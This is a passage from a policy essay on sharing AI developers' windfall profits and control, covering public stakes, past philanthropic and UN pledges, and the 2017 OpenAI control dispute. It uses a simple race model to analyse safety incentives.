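Other proposals would tax something besides profit. Some have proposed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process, and in 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots the way governments tax the workers those robots replace. Both taxes would raise money before the companies were profitable, but they would also make the technology more expensive to use. Gates saw slowing automation as a possible benefit.

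Economically, a non-voting stake of 5 percent is close to a permanent 5 percent tax on whatever a company pays its owners. Congress can cut a tax at any time, while a stake lasts until its holder sells it or gives it back. A stake also has a market price before the company has any profits to tax. Sanders relied on this when he told the Senate that he wanted to tax the companies' stock because it was far more valuable than their profits.

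The Oxford argument that a pledge is politically easier to obtain than a tax is now somewhat weaker. A Republican president has spoken warmly of public ownership, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Companies may therefore resist a tax less than the Oxford group feared.

Congress has passed nothing, and Roll Call thought Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under Republican control. Anthropic, by contrast, issued the shares about a month after announcing its Fund. Sanders said the companies are harder to negotiate with because they can spend against their opponents in elections. This fits the Oxford warning that firms will have more power to resist once they are rich. A private pledge remains easier to obtain than a tax, though Anthropic's is also much easier to abandon.

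Both 2026 proposals would pay only Americans, which strengthens the Oxford argument that national taxes do little for people abroad. Congress could decide to send part of the money abroad. Other governments can tax what American AI companies sell in their countries, but poor countries would raise little because those sales are small there.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that taxes tend to do less good per dollar than the best charities. That is a fair point about malaria prevention, but they compare an average tax dollar with an exceptionally good donation, and a windfall distributor might spend no better than a government.

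### What happens to the race

A developer that refuses to join a voluntary pledge could attract the investors that participating developers lose. A law could solve this problem among American developers by binding all of them. The assurance contract that Bova and colleagues proposed has the same aim, but it fails if even one developer refuses to join.

A public stake in every firm makes the firms more careful only if they care what the public receives. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, if each firm values the public's money 80 percent as much as its own, a 5 percent stake in both firms raises the winner's safety only from 0.40 to 0.42, while a 50 percent stake raises it to 0.72. If the firms do not care what the public receives, the winner's safety stays at 0.40 with either stake.

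In Gan's model, a windfall pledge slows the race because it shrinks the prize but not the laboratories' existing businesses. A public stake would lack this advantage because it takes the same percentage of both. Sanders's bill could even make the race worse. Once Google's AI systems were a separate company, an accident could destroy that company without its owners also losing the search engine.

The bill's voting rights might slow the race more than its money would. Suppose that Birch's managers want to skip four months of tests to overtake Alder. The government owns half of each firm, so it gains nothing if Birch wins instead, and its representatives have no financial reason to approve the plan. They also have a legal duty to consider public safety. If they hold half the seats on Birch's board, they can block the plan without knowing what Alder is doing.

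Whether the law would permit this is less certain. The commission could not use its votes in ways that had "the effect of coordinating" the competitive conduct of rival companies, and a judge might decide that slowing releases at every developer had that effect. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce the rule when every representative has the same goals. It compares the arrangement to one person sitting on the boards of two competitors, which US antitrust law forbids. It worries that the companies would stop competing, but a safety advocate would want the bill to reduce competition to release first. A president who wanted faster releases could also use the votes, if he could find commissioners who agreed with him.

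None of this would restrain a developer abroad. Under the bill, an American company that moved its headquarters to another country would still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept most of the stock, or if its managers and a quarter of its staff, assets or income stayed in the United States. But these rules could not stop investors from backing a new company in another country. Critics also told The Center Square that the plan would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work offshore.

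If Alder is American and Birch is Chinese, the law binds only Alder. Birch may not care whether the money goes to the American public or to Alder's owners, in which case the winner's safety stays at 0.40. If the tax also made it harder for Alder to raise money and cut its lead from 0.2 to 0.15, safety would fall to 0.30. A one-time grant of a 5 percent stake would have little effect on Alder's lead, but the duty to match every new share could shrink the lead much more.

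## How profit and wealth pledges outside AI have been kept

O'Keefe and colleagues took inspiration for the windfall clause from earlier promises in business, public policy and personal philanthropy. No company has ever owed a payment under a windfall clause, so such promises are the best evidence of whether people keep a pledge to share a fortune they don't yet have. Four are worth comparing: Google's promise of 1 percent of its equity and profits, the Giving Pledge that billionaires sign, a United Nations fund for users of genetic data, and an agreement on vaccines for an influenza pandemic.

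### Google's 1 percent

In Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told prospective shareholders that the company would contribute employee time and, as quoted by Innovations for Poverty Action, "1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to solving urgent world problems.

Google at first planned a charitable foundation. In January 2005, the Los Angeles Times article *Google to Launch a Foundation* reported that the company would give the foundation the promised stock that year (2.7 million shares worth more than $500 million), as well as 1 percent of profits.

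By October the plan was much looser. Google would spend the value of 3 million shares over 20 years, with no fixed schedule, according to NextBillion (2005). Google (2005) grouped the work under a new umbrella, Google.org, which covered the foundation, some of the company's own projects and investments in for-profit businesses. The foundation received about $90 million, or a tenth of the share commitment. techpartner.news reported that Google would invest up to $175 million more over the next three years.

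The promise allowed all of this because it included the words "in some form." The Los Angeles Times noted in its report on Anthropic's company-owned Fund that Google.org is a division of Google. Google kept control of the money until spending it, except for the portion that went to the foundation.

The promise became more expensive as Google grew. One percent of its profits was just under $10 million in 2005. In 2024 its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion, 1 percent of which was about $1 billion. Stock splits have turned each 2005 share into 40, so the 3 million promised shares would now be 120 million, worth $12 billion for every $100 of the share price.

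Google's payments are harder to establish. In the online forum thread *Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Astronuc put Google.org's commitments by 2008 at over $100 million. In 2017 Google announced $1 billion in grants over five years. Alphabet's profits from 2018 to 2022 were about $241 billion, so 1 percent would have been about $2.4 billion, not counting the shares. Google also gives away advertising and staff time, which might make up some of the difference. The 20 years ended in October 2025, and Google does not appear to have published an account comparing its giving with the 3 million shares.

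### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die. The pledge is not legally binding, signers name no recipient, and the administrators do not track who has given what.

The most detailed outside count is *The Giving Pledge at 15*, by Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Policy Studies, a research centre that wants tighter rules on philanthropy. It draws on foundation tax returns, press reports and donors' own announcements. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 were still alive and still billionaires. Only Laura and John Arnold had given away half their wealth, with $4.76 billion donated and $2.93 billion left. On average the 32 had given 17.8 percent, a little over a third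 of what they promised. The others would have to give another $367 billion to reach half.

The one-in-32 figure makes the record look worse than it is. It covers only people who are still billionaires, so it leaves out seven signers who dropped below a billion dollars largely because they gave so much away. Living signers also have until they die to keep the promise.

The 22 American signers who have died are a fairer test. Eight gave away at least half of their wealth, including Chuck Feeney, who gave away his whole $8 billion fortune before he died. Thirteen gave less than half, although some of their estates were still unsettled. The dollar totals are less reliable than these counts, because Collins and colleagues value all 22 fortunes at $43.4 billion at death but value a subset of them, the fortunes of the 14 who signed in 2010, at $59 billion.

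Many living signers fell behind because their fortunes grew faster than they gave. The combined wealth of the 32 rose by 283 percent in 15 years, or about 9.4 percent a year. Collins and colleagues put the annual rate at almost 19 percent, but that ignores compounding. If a fortune grows at 9.4 percent a year and its owner gives away 5 percent of it every year, after 15 years the owner is 78 percent richer and has given only 38 percent by the measure used in the count. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's wealth grew by more than 4,000 percent over the period. Anthropic's founders, who have made a similar, non-binding promise, could fall behind for the same reason.

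Much of the money counted as given has also not reached a working charity. The 2010 signers have donated about $206 billion, 80 percent of it to private foundations. The foundations set up by the living signers held $120 billion in 2023.

Buffett's giving is more structured than the pledge requires. In 2006 he set aside $36 billion of stock in his company, and every year he has given 5 percent of what remained to the Gates Foundation, on condition that it spend each year's gift in full by the following year. He had given about $55 billion in total by 2024. But the foundation has no claim to his whole fortune, and that year he announced that his gifts to it would end with his death and that his children would distribute the rest of his estate through a charitable trust.

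A spokeswoman for the pledge told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had created "new norms of generosity" and mobilised billions of dollars. That may be true, but nobody knows what the signers would have given without it, and people who sign are probably more generous than those who don't.

### The Cali Fund

Companies develop medicines, cosmetics and crops using the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes, which they can download free from public databases. In 2024, almost every country agreed to set up a fund through which these companies could share the gains with the countries and communities that conserve those species. The United Nations launched it as the Cali Fund in February 2025.

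The Cali Fund's terms resemble a small windfall clause, but no contract binds companies to them. A company should pay 1 percent of its profits or 0.1 percent of its revenue if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* describes these rates as "indicative" and payment as voluntary. Companies that pay receive a certificate.

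The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists a single contribution to the Fund by the end of 2025, $1,000 from the British company TierraViva AI. The Fund had earned $7 in interest, paid a $10 fee and distributed nothing, which left $997. By November 10, 2026, five small companies had paid a total of $10,588, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*.

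In one study, Makowska-Curran, of the London School of Economics, estimated that the Fund would receive $3.6 billion a year if all 21,690 eligible companies paid, and about $0.9 billion a year under "realistic voluntary uptake". In 20 months, the Fund collected less than $3 for every $1 million of the higher annual estimate. The lower estimate is about 85,000 times the amount collected.

No large drug company has paid into the Cali Fund. *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*, a UA.News article relaying The Guardian, reports a calculation that the 15 largest could have contributed $756 million based on their 2025 results. Their profits came to about $161 billion, and 1 percent of that is $1.6 billion. The reported figure is presumably lower because companies can choose to contribute 0.1 percent of revenue instead, which is less than 1 percent of profit for any company with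 a profit margin above 10 percent. A company that made a loss would choose the profit measure and owe nothing. A windfall clause should therefore not let a signatory choose between two measures after seeing its results.

Companies have several reasons not to pay into the Fund. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, says in *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (The Straits Times) that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. No country has a law that rewards paying. Brazil, India and South Africa already charge for the use of their genetic resources, so companies fear paying twice. They also want safeguards on how the Fund would spend their money. The drug industry's trade federation says the Fund overlaps with existing law and does not reflect how companies use the data.

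Some of these complaints are reasonable, and better rules might answer them. But when governments met in Armenia in October 2026, they confirmed the rates and put off most of the remaining rules until 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. Astrid Schomaker, head of the biodiversity convention's secretariat, called the sum disappointing but said companies needed time to trust a new fund, according to El Espectador's *COP17*.

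A much smaller promise to the Fund seems to have been kept almost in full. In October two companies had pledged a specific further sum, $3,571, and over the next few weeks the Fund's receipts rose by $3,503, presumably from the same companies.

### Vaccines promised before a pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) has been more successful with influenza because it controls samples of new flu viruses, which companies need to develop vaccines. National laboratories send these samples to its network. Indonesia stopped sending its bird flu samples around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. After negotiations, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

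Under the framework, a vaccine maker that wants samples of viruses with pandemic potential signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate about a tenth of the pandemic vaccine it produces, reserve a tenth for WHO to buy at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO receives its share as the doses come off the production line, so it does not have to wait for rich countries' orders to be filled.

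The vaccine contracts are close to a windfall clause in form. A company signs a contract to supply a named body with part of the company's output if a rare event happens. Nobody yet knows whether companies will keep this promise, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. Covid-19 did not trigger the contracts, which cover only influenza.

WHO relied on voluntary gifts in the 2009 pandemic. Governments and manufacturers pledged about 200 million doses, and 78 million reached 77 countries, mostly in 2010, after the worst had passed in many places. The disease was also milder than people had feared, so countries wanted fewer doses. The contracts should make delivery faster and more certain, but they bind only the companies. In 2009 Australia told the vaccine maker CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States, and a government could do the same again.

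Companies that use WHO's influenza network owe annual contributions totaling $28 million, about half of the network's running costs. They paid more than $200 million in the first decade, when full payment at that rate would have been $280 million. Some paid late or not at all, but this record is far better than that of the Cali Fund, which seeks contributions from some of the same companies.

### What would carry over to a windfall

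| Promise | Legal force | What the promiser gets | Paid | Full payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 1 percent | None evident | Goodwill | $1 billion in grants announced for five years | $2.4 billion from 2018–2022 profits, plus the shares |
| Giving Pledge, 32 living billionaires | None | Reputation | 17.8% of wealth | 50% of wealth |
| Cali Fund | None | A certificate | $10,588 in 20 months | $3.6 billion a year |
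| Influenza framework, money | Condition of using the network | Virus samples | Over $200 million in ten years | $280 million |
| Influenza framework, vaccines | Contract | Virus samples | Nothing due yet | Roughly a tenth of the signatories' pandemic vaccine |

The Cali Fund and the influenza framework differ mainly in what a company loses by refusing. A company can get genetic sequences without paying the Cali Fund, but a vaccine maker that refuses WHO's terms may not get the virus. Vaccine makers will also need new samples in later years because influenza keeps changing. A windfall distributor could offer publicity and goodwill when the firm signs, but decades later it would have nothing the firm still needed. A government would have more influence if it kept supplying something essential, such as electricity or permits for data centres, and the firm could not easily move elsewhere.

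A pledge needs more than a named recipient with a bank account, since the Cali Fund has both. At Google, an early transfer made the difference. The $90 million that went to the foundation left the company, while Google could still decide when and how to spend the rest. This supports the proposal to give a distributor shares on the day a firm signs.

The evidence for small early payments is weaker. After TierraViva AI paid its $1,000, a spokesperson for the biodiversity convention told Carbon Brief that the payment showed the Cali Fund was fully operational, and hoped for further announcements soon. Only four other small companies have paid since. The yearly payments to WHO keep the companies in contact with it and give both sides practice, but they don't show that a company would hand over a tenth of its vaccine while its own country was short of it. Similarly, in the Oxford example, a firm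 that had paid $250 million a year without complaint would face a very different decision when it owed $488 billion.

None of those who made these pledges became powerful enough to ignore a court. Google, whose profits grew about a hundredfold between 2005 and 2024, comes closest. It never had to defy anyone, because its founders had left it free to decide what counted as payment. A windfall clause with an exact formula would remove that freedom, but the firm would help write the formula and would have the same interest in keeping it vague.

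The Giving Pledge has a final date, because every signer eventually dies and an executor divides the estate. Even so, only eight of the 22 signers who have died are known to have given away half their wealth. A company can exist indefinitely, so if its pledge sets no date for payment, it can stay within the terms without ever paying.

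## The objection that developers race for control, not profit

A profit pledge reduces only the financial reward for building the first very powerful AI system. Whoever builds it may also decide what it does, who can use it and which values it follows. A developer who wanted that power could pledge away most of its profits and still hurry. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a pledge makes developers more careful. It doesn't weaken the case for the clause as a way to share a windfall, because the developer would still owe the money.

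Control can mean running a company or having the power over other people that the company's AI might one day provide. Nearly all the evidence is about running companies. This evidence supports the objection only to the extent that people wanted to run a company because of what its AI might become.

### Splitting the prize

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is "divisible and fungible", which means that a winner can give away any fraction of it and that one part is as good as another. They describe the prize as profits and mention that it could also be market share or economic power. But a contract can transfer half of a year's profits far more easily than half of the power to decide how an AI system behaves.

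Suppose that in the race between Alder and Birch, control makes up 80 percent of the prize and money the other 20 percent. If both firms pledge half of their profits, they pledge only 10 percent of the prize. With an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.2, the reduced enmity is 0.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.2), or 0.46. Alder's lead of 0.2 then produces a safety of 0.44, barely above the 0.40 without a pledge. If the whole prize were money, the same pledge would raise safety to 0.72.

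| Control's share of the prize | Safety if both pledge half their profits | Safety if both pledge all their profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.41 | 0.42 |

If control is 80 percent of the prize, the chance of disaster is still 52 percent even when the firms give away every dollar. A profit pledge can get the winner to take full precautions only if control is no more than about 35 percent of the prize. Nobody has measured the real proportion, and it probably differs between people in the same company.

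The table may overstate the pledge's benefit, because it assumes that Birch feels the same enmity towards Alder's control as towards Alder's money. Alder's wealth does Birch little harm, but Alder could use its control against Birch. If Birch's enmity is 0.2 towards the money and 0.575 towards the control, it still averages 0.5 over the whole prize, but pledging half the profits raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.41.

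### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders fell out over who would run the company, and their litigation has made many of their emails public. They had worried about control from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that somebody would build AI anyway and it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

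By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders believed they needed billions of dollars for computing power. According to OpenAI's timeline *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), they all agreed to set up a for-profit company and spent about six weeks negotiating its terms. Musk wanted to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, wrote that he seemed unwilling to budge from his demand for 50 to 60 percent of the shares. DW reported that Altman testified Musk had at first suggested 90 percent.

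In an email that September, Musk proposed that his class of investors appoint four directors and the other founders three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 members or more. At 16, he would have a quarter of the votes, the smallest share he was comfortable with. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join opposed them, they should probably lose. At the trial in 2026, he told jurors that new investors would soon have diluted his majority, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

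Musk's proposed rules would have let him delay that change. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so on a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could have kept it from growing. This was a rough proposal in a late-night email, and the others might have negotiated a better rule. But Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said that when the others asked Musk what would happen if he died, Musk answered that perhaps he should pass control to his children.

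The talks ended on September 20, when co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. Sutskever warned that the proposed structure could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI, whatever he intended at the time. Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if that would let them keep working with Musk. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected with his political goals. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

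The email supports OpenAI's account that control was the sticking point, because two people who offer to surrender their shares are not negotiating for more money. So does Brockman's testimony that Musk rejected proposals to limit his authority, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026).

Money also mattered. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the hope of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from pressing Musk on control earlier. Brockman had asked in his private notes what would take him to $1 billion. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", Fortune (2026) reported. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's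 Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He testified that he put the company's mission before his pay. Musk claimed that the others had gone back on an agreement because they wanted to own as much of the company as possible.

OpenAI says Musk also had a use for money, telling the others that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. A 55 percent stake would have been worth that much once the company was worth about $145 billion. A company of that size would almost certainly owe nothing under the Oxford clause, so the clause would not have reduced the $80 billion.

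A profit pledge would not have settled the dispute either, because it would not have given anyone a vote. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. The argument over who should control OpenAI helped lead to his founding of another developer, xAI, in 2023, four years after OpenAI had capped its investors' returns.

### How far to trust the documents

OpenAI selected and partly redacted the emails it published while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively. One of their filings presented him as insisting that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour, but the fuller call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show that he was discussing how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company. Some of the longer extracts reflect badly on OpenAI. In November 2017, Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out".

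The witnesses testified almost nine years after the events and had billions of dollars at stake. No court has decided whose account is right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026).

Even a complete record might not reveal why someone wanted control. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed it because he had suffered from not having it in the past, which is an ordinary business reason. A founder might also want control to protect an investment, or to stop investors from overruling safety decisions. The emails are strong evidence that people at the top of an AI company fought over control and thought of it as control over AGI, but weak evidence that any of them wanted to dominate other people.

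### Other signs of what developers want

Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, but they jointly keep 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. They presumably value those votes for something besides money. However, founders of ordinary technology companies also hold special voting shares, so the arrangement doesn't show that Anthropic's founders expect AI to give them unusual power.

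Altman's position fits the objection better. He has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he told the court he holds an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator. Because he has so little claim on the profits, a pledge to share them would take almost nothing from him, and it would leave his authority intact.

Spending far ahead of revenue is weaker evidence that developers want something other than profit. In December 2018, before OpenAI had a commercial product, Musk wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". A company could accept losses of hundreds of billions of dollars for purely financial reasons, because a one in ten chance of the Oxford windfall within ten years would be worth about $2.1 trillion before tax.

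Leaders' statements suggest further motives. OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that Musk had cared about winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk had warned in January 2018 that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without dramatic action. Fear of irrelevance, like greed or a wish to rule, widens the gap between winning and losing. According to Fortune (2026), Altman testified that he and his colleagues had founded OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. Someone who believes that has a reason to race against anyone who might seize control.

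In a calmer email to Musk that same January, Brockman wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race. In the race model, this attitude corresponds to an enmity well below 1, which makes a race safer whatever the prize is. But Brockman listed the attitude among the things OpenAI needed to communicate to keep the moral high ground, which he called its biggest tool, so he was partly discussing public relations.

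In September 2026 the leaders of several developers spoke in favour of slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that developers admit outside evaluators and coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him and that Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

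These offers do not show whether the leaders want profit or control. A disaster would deprive them of either, so they might prefer a slower race whichever they want. A slower race might also appeal to a developer in front that hopes to keep its lead, or to one behind that hopes to catch up. Developers risk little by making these offers until somebody can check whether they keep them.

If Alder and Birch could bind themselves to full precautions, Alder's expected payoff would rise from 0.40 to 1 and Birch's from 0.20 to 0.50. This remedy would work whether the prize was money or control, and regardless of how anyone divided it.

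### Why money still matters in a race for control

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that wealth is one of the main ways to get power. Musk's part in the 2017 talks is a small example. OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million partway through the talks to pressure the others.

If part of the winner's control comes from its money, a profit pledge shrinks that part too. Suppose again that control is 80 percent of the prize, but that half of this control depends on wealth. Pledging half the profits then gives away 30 percent of the prize instead of 10, and safety rises to 0.54. This assumes the winner gives up control of the pledged money. A chief executive who chose the recipients would keep much of the influence. At the Oxford rates, the winner would also keep more than enough money to buy influence.

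Investors have different motives from founders. People who bought Anthropic's shares knew that the founders would keep a majority of the votes, so most were presumably paying for future profits. Founders who want control need these investors' money to build their systems, and a pledge makes that money more expensive. Suppose a company will be worth $125 billion after it raises $25 billion. Investors would normally want 20 percent of the shares, but they would want 40 percent if the company had pledged half its profits. Founders who owned everything beforehand, with one vote per share, would then keep 60 percent of the votes instead of 80.

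A large pledge therefore costs founders some control, even if they care nothing for the money. Special voting shares remove this cost.

Employees may care about pay, the mission or the power of the systems they build. In the same January email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over compensation. OpenAI was still a nonprofit then and already had a reputation for its mission. His remark counts against the Oxford group's expectation that a public-spirited pledge would help a firm recruit, although it describes only one company at one time. A pledge that halved the value of employees' shares might lead some of them to leave for a rival.

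O'Keefe and colleagues also describe the clause as a costly signal that a firm intends to develop AI ethically. Such a signal reassures a rival only if an untrustworthy firm would lose more by sending it than a trustworthy one would. A profit pledge meets this condition when the untrustworthy firm is greedy, but not when it wants power above all, because such a firm would happily give up the money. The contract that Altman says Musk refused to sign would have been more informative, because giving up control later is a much greater sacrifice for someone who intends to keep it than for someone who already plans to give it up.

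### When governments race

Musk and Brockman were discussing state rivalry before they fell out. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that China would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to go from nonprofit to company and eventually become a government project, with question marks in place of a date for that last step.

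A government might want AI mainly for its military advantage over another country. Sharing that advantage equally with the rival would eliminate it, whereas two countries that divide a profit can both be richer. If money is 5 percent of what two governments are racing for, pledging half of the money raises safety from 0.40 to 0.41.

O'Keefe and colleagues define a firm broadly enough to include a nation, but they concentrate on private companies and note that other bodies would need a measure other than profit. Even a private signatory might owe nothing if its country won the race. If a government took over Alder's system for its armed forces and paid only Alder's costs, Alder would have no windfall profit to share.

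The clause could still reduce some international friction. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it would protect a firm operating abroad, because the host country would share in the windfall. If a government nationalised a company that had promised to share its profits worldwide, other countries would also have a reason to object. This might matter to small countries deciding whether to welcome a foreign developer.

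A profit-sharing pledge would matter much less to a military rival. At about $30 per person a year, the Oxford payment from a firm earning 2 percent of gross world product would give China's 1.4 billion people a total of about $42 billion a year. That is unlikely to reconcile Beijing to American military superiority. Governments would have to address military rivalry directly by agreeing on limits for military AI and ways to check them.

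### Sharing control as well as money

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their clause distributes profits from AI but not control of it, and that this could worsen an imbalance of power between the firms that have the technology and everyone else. They leave open whether people should eventually share control fully, and hope that discussing profits will be a useful start.

In the split-prize example, pledging half of the control and none of the money would raise safety to 0.61. Pledging half of both would raise it to 0.72, the same as in a race for money alone. These figures depend on Birch valuing control by the new holder 80 percent as much as its own. Pledging control to a body that always did what Alder's founders wanted would not reassure Birch.

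Voting stock is the simplest addition. The Oxford group preferred non-voting shares, partly to avoid the problems of selling large stakes in companies, but a firm could give the distributor shares with votes. If a company has 100 shares and its founder holds 10 of them, with ten votes each, the founder has 53 percent of the votes. If the company then issues 25 ordinary voting shares to a charity, the charity gets 20 percent of the company but only 12 percent of the votes. The founder's share of the votes falls to 47 percent, so even this modest gift ends the founder's majority.

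Founders who want control will be more reluctant to give up voting stock than money. A pledge of voting stock also works only if shareholders choose the board. In 2017, Brockman asked Zilis what power a percentage of the shares would give, because Musk's proposal seemed to leave all the power with the board and guarantee Musk seats on it. A charity that depends on income from its shares might also vote for faster releases.

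The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust don't face that temptation, because they have no financial stake in the company. They also elect a majority of its directors, which is more than a typical charity with voting stock could do. But they represent neither the public nor Anthropic's rivals. They would reassure a competitor only if they could refuse the founders something they badly wanted.

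OpenAI's history gives reason for doubt. During the 2017 talks, Musk apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual. In 2023, almost the whole staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. The threat proved very powerful, and it helped Altman against the board. Zvi Mowshowitz sees a similar weakness in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

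A firm could also promise in advance to hand over control once its systems became powerful enough, which would be the closest equivalent to a windfall clause. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws under which OpenAI would need its board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI later gave its nonprofit the right to govern AGI, then gave up that arrangement in the 2025 restructuring. Such a promise needs a trigger, and deciding whether a system counts as AGI is far harder than measuring a year's profit. An independent panel could decide, but it would know less about the system than the company did.

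Bringing in outside evaluators shares less power but may be easier to achieve. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting them work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who can only observe and report don't change the prize, but they can make an agreement to take precautions believable. If Alder took full precautions, Birch could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. An evaluator who reported this in time would give Alder a chance to respond, which would make cheating less attractive.

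In the original race model, teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Evaluators should therefore tell competitors whether a developer is keeping its promised precautions, but not how close it is to winning.
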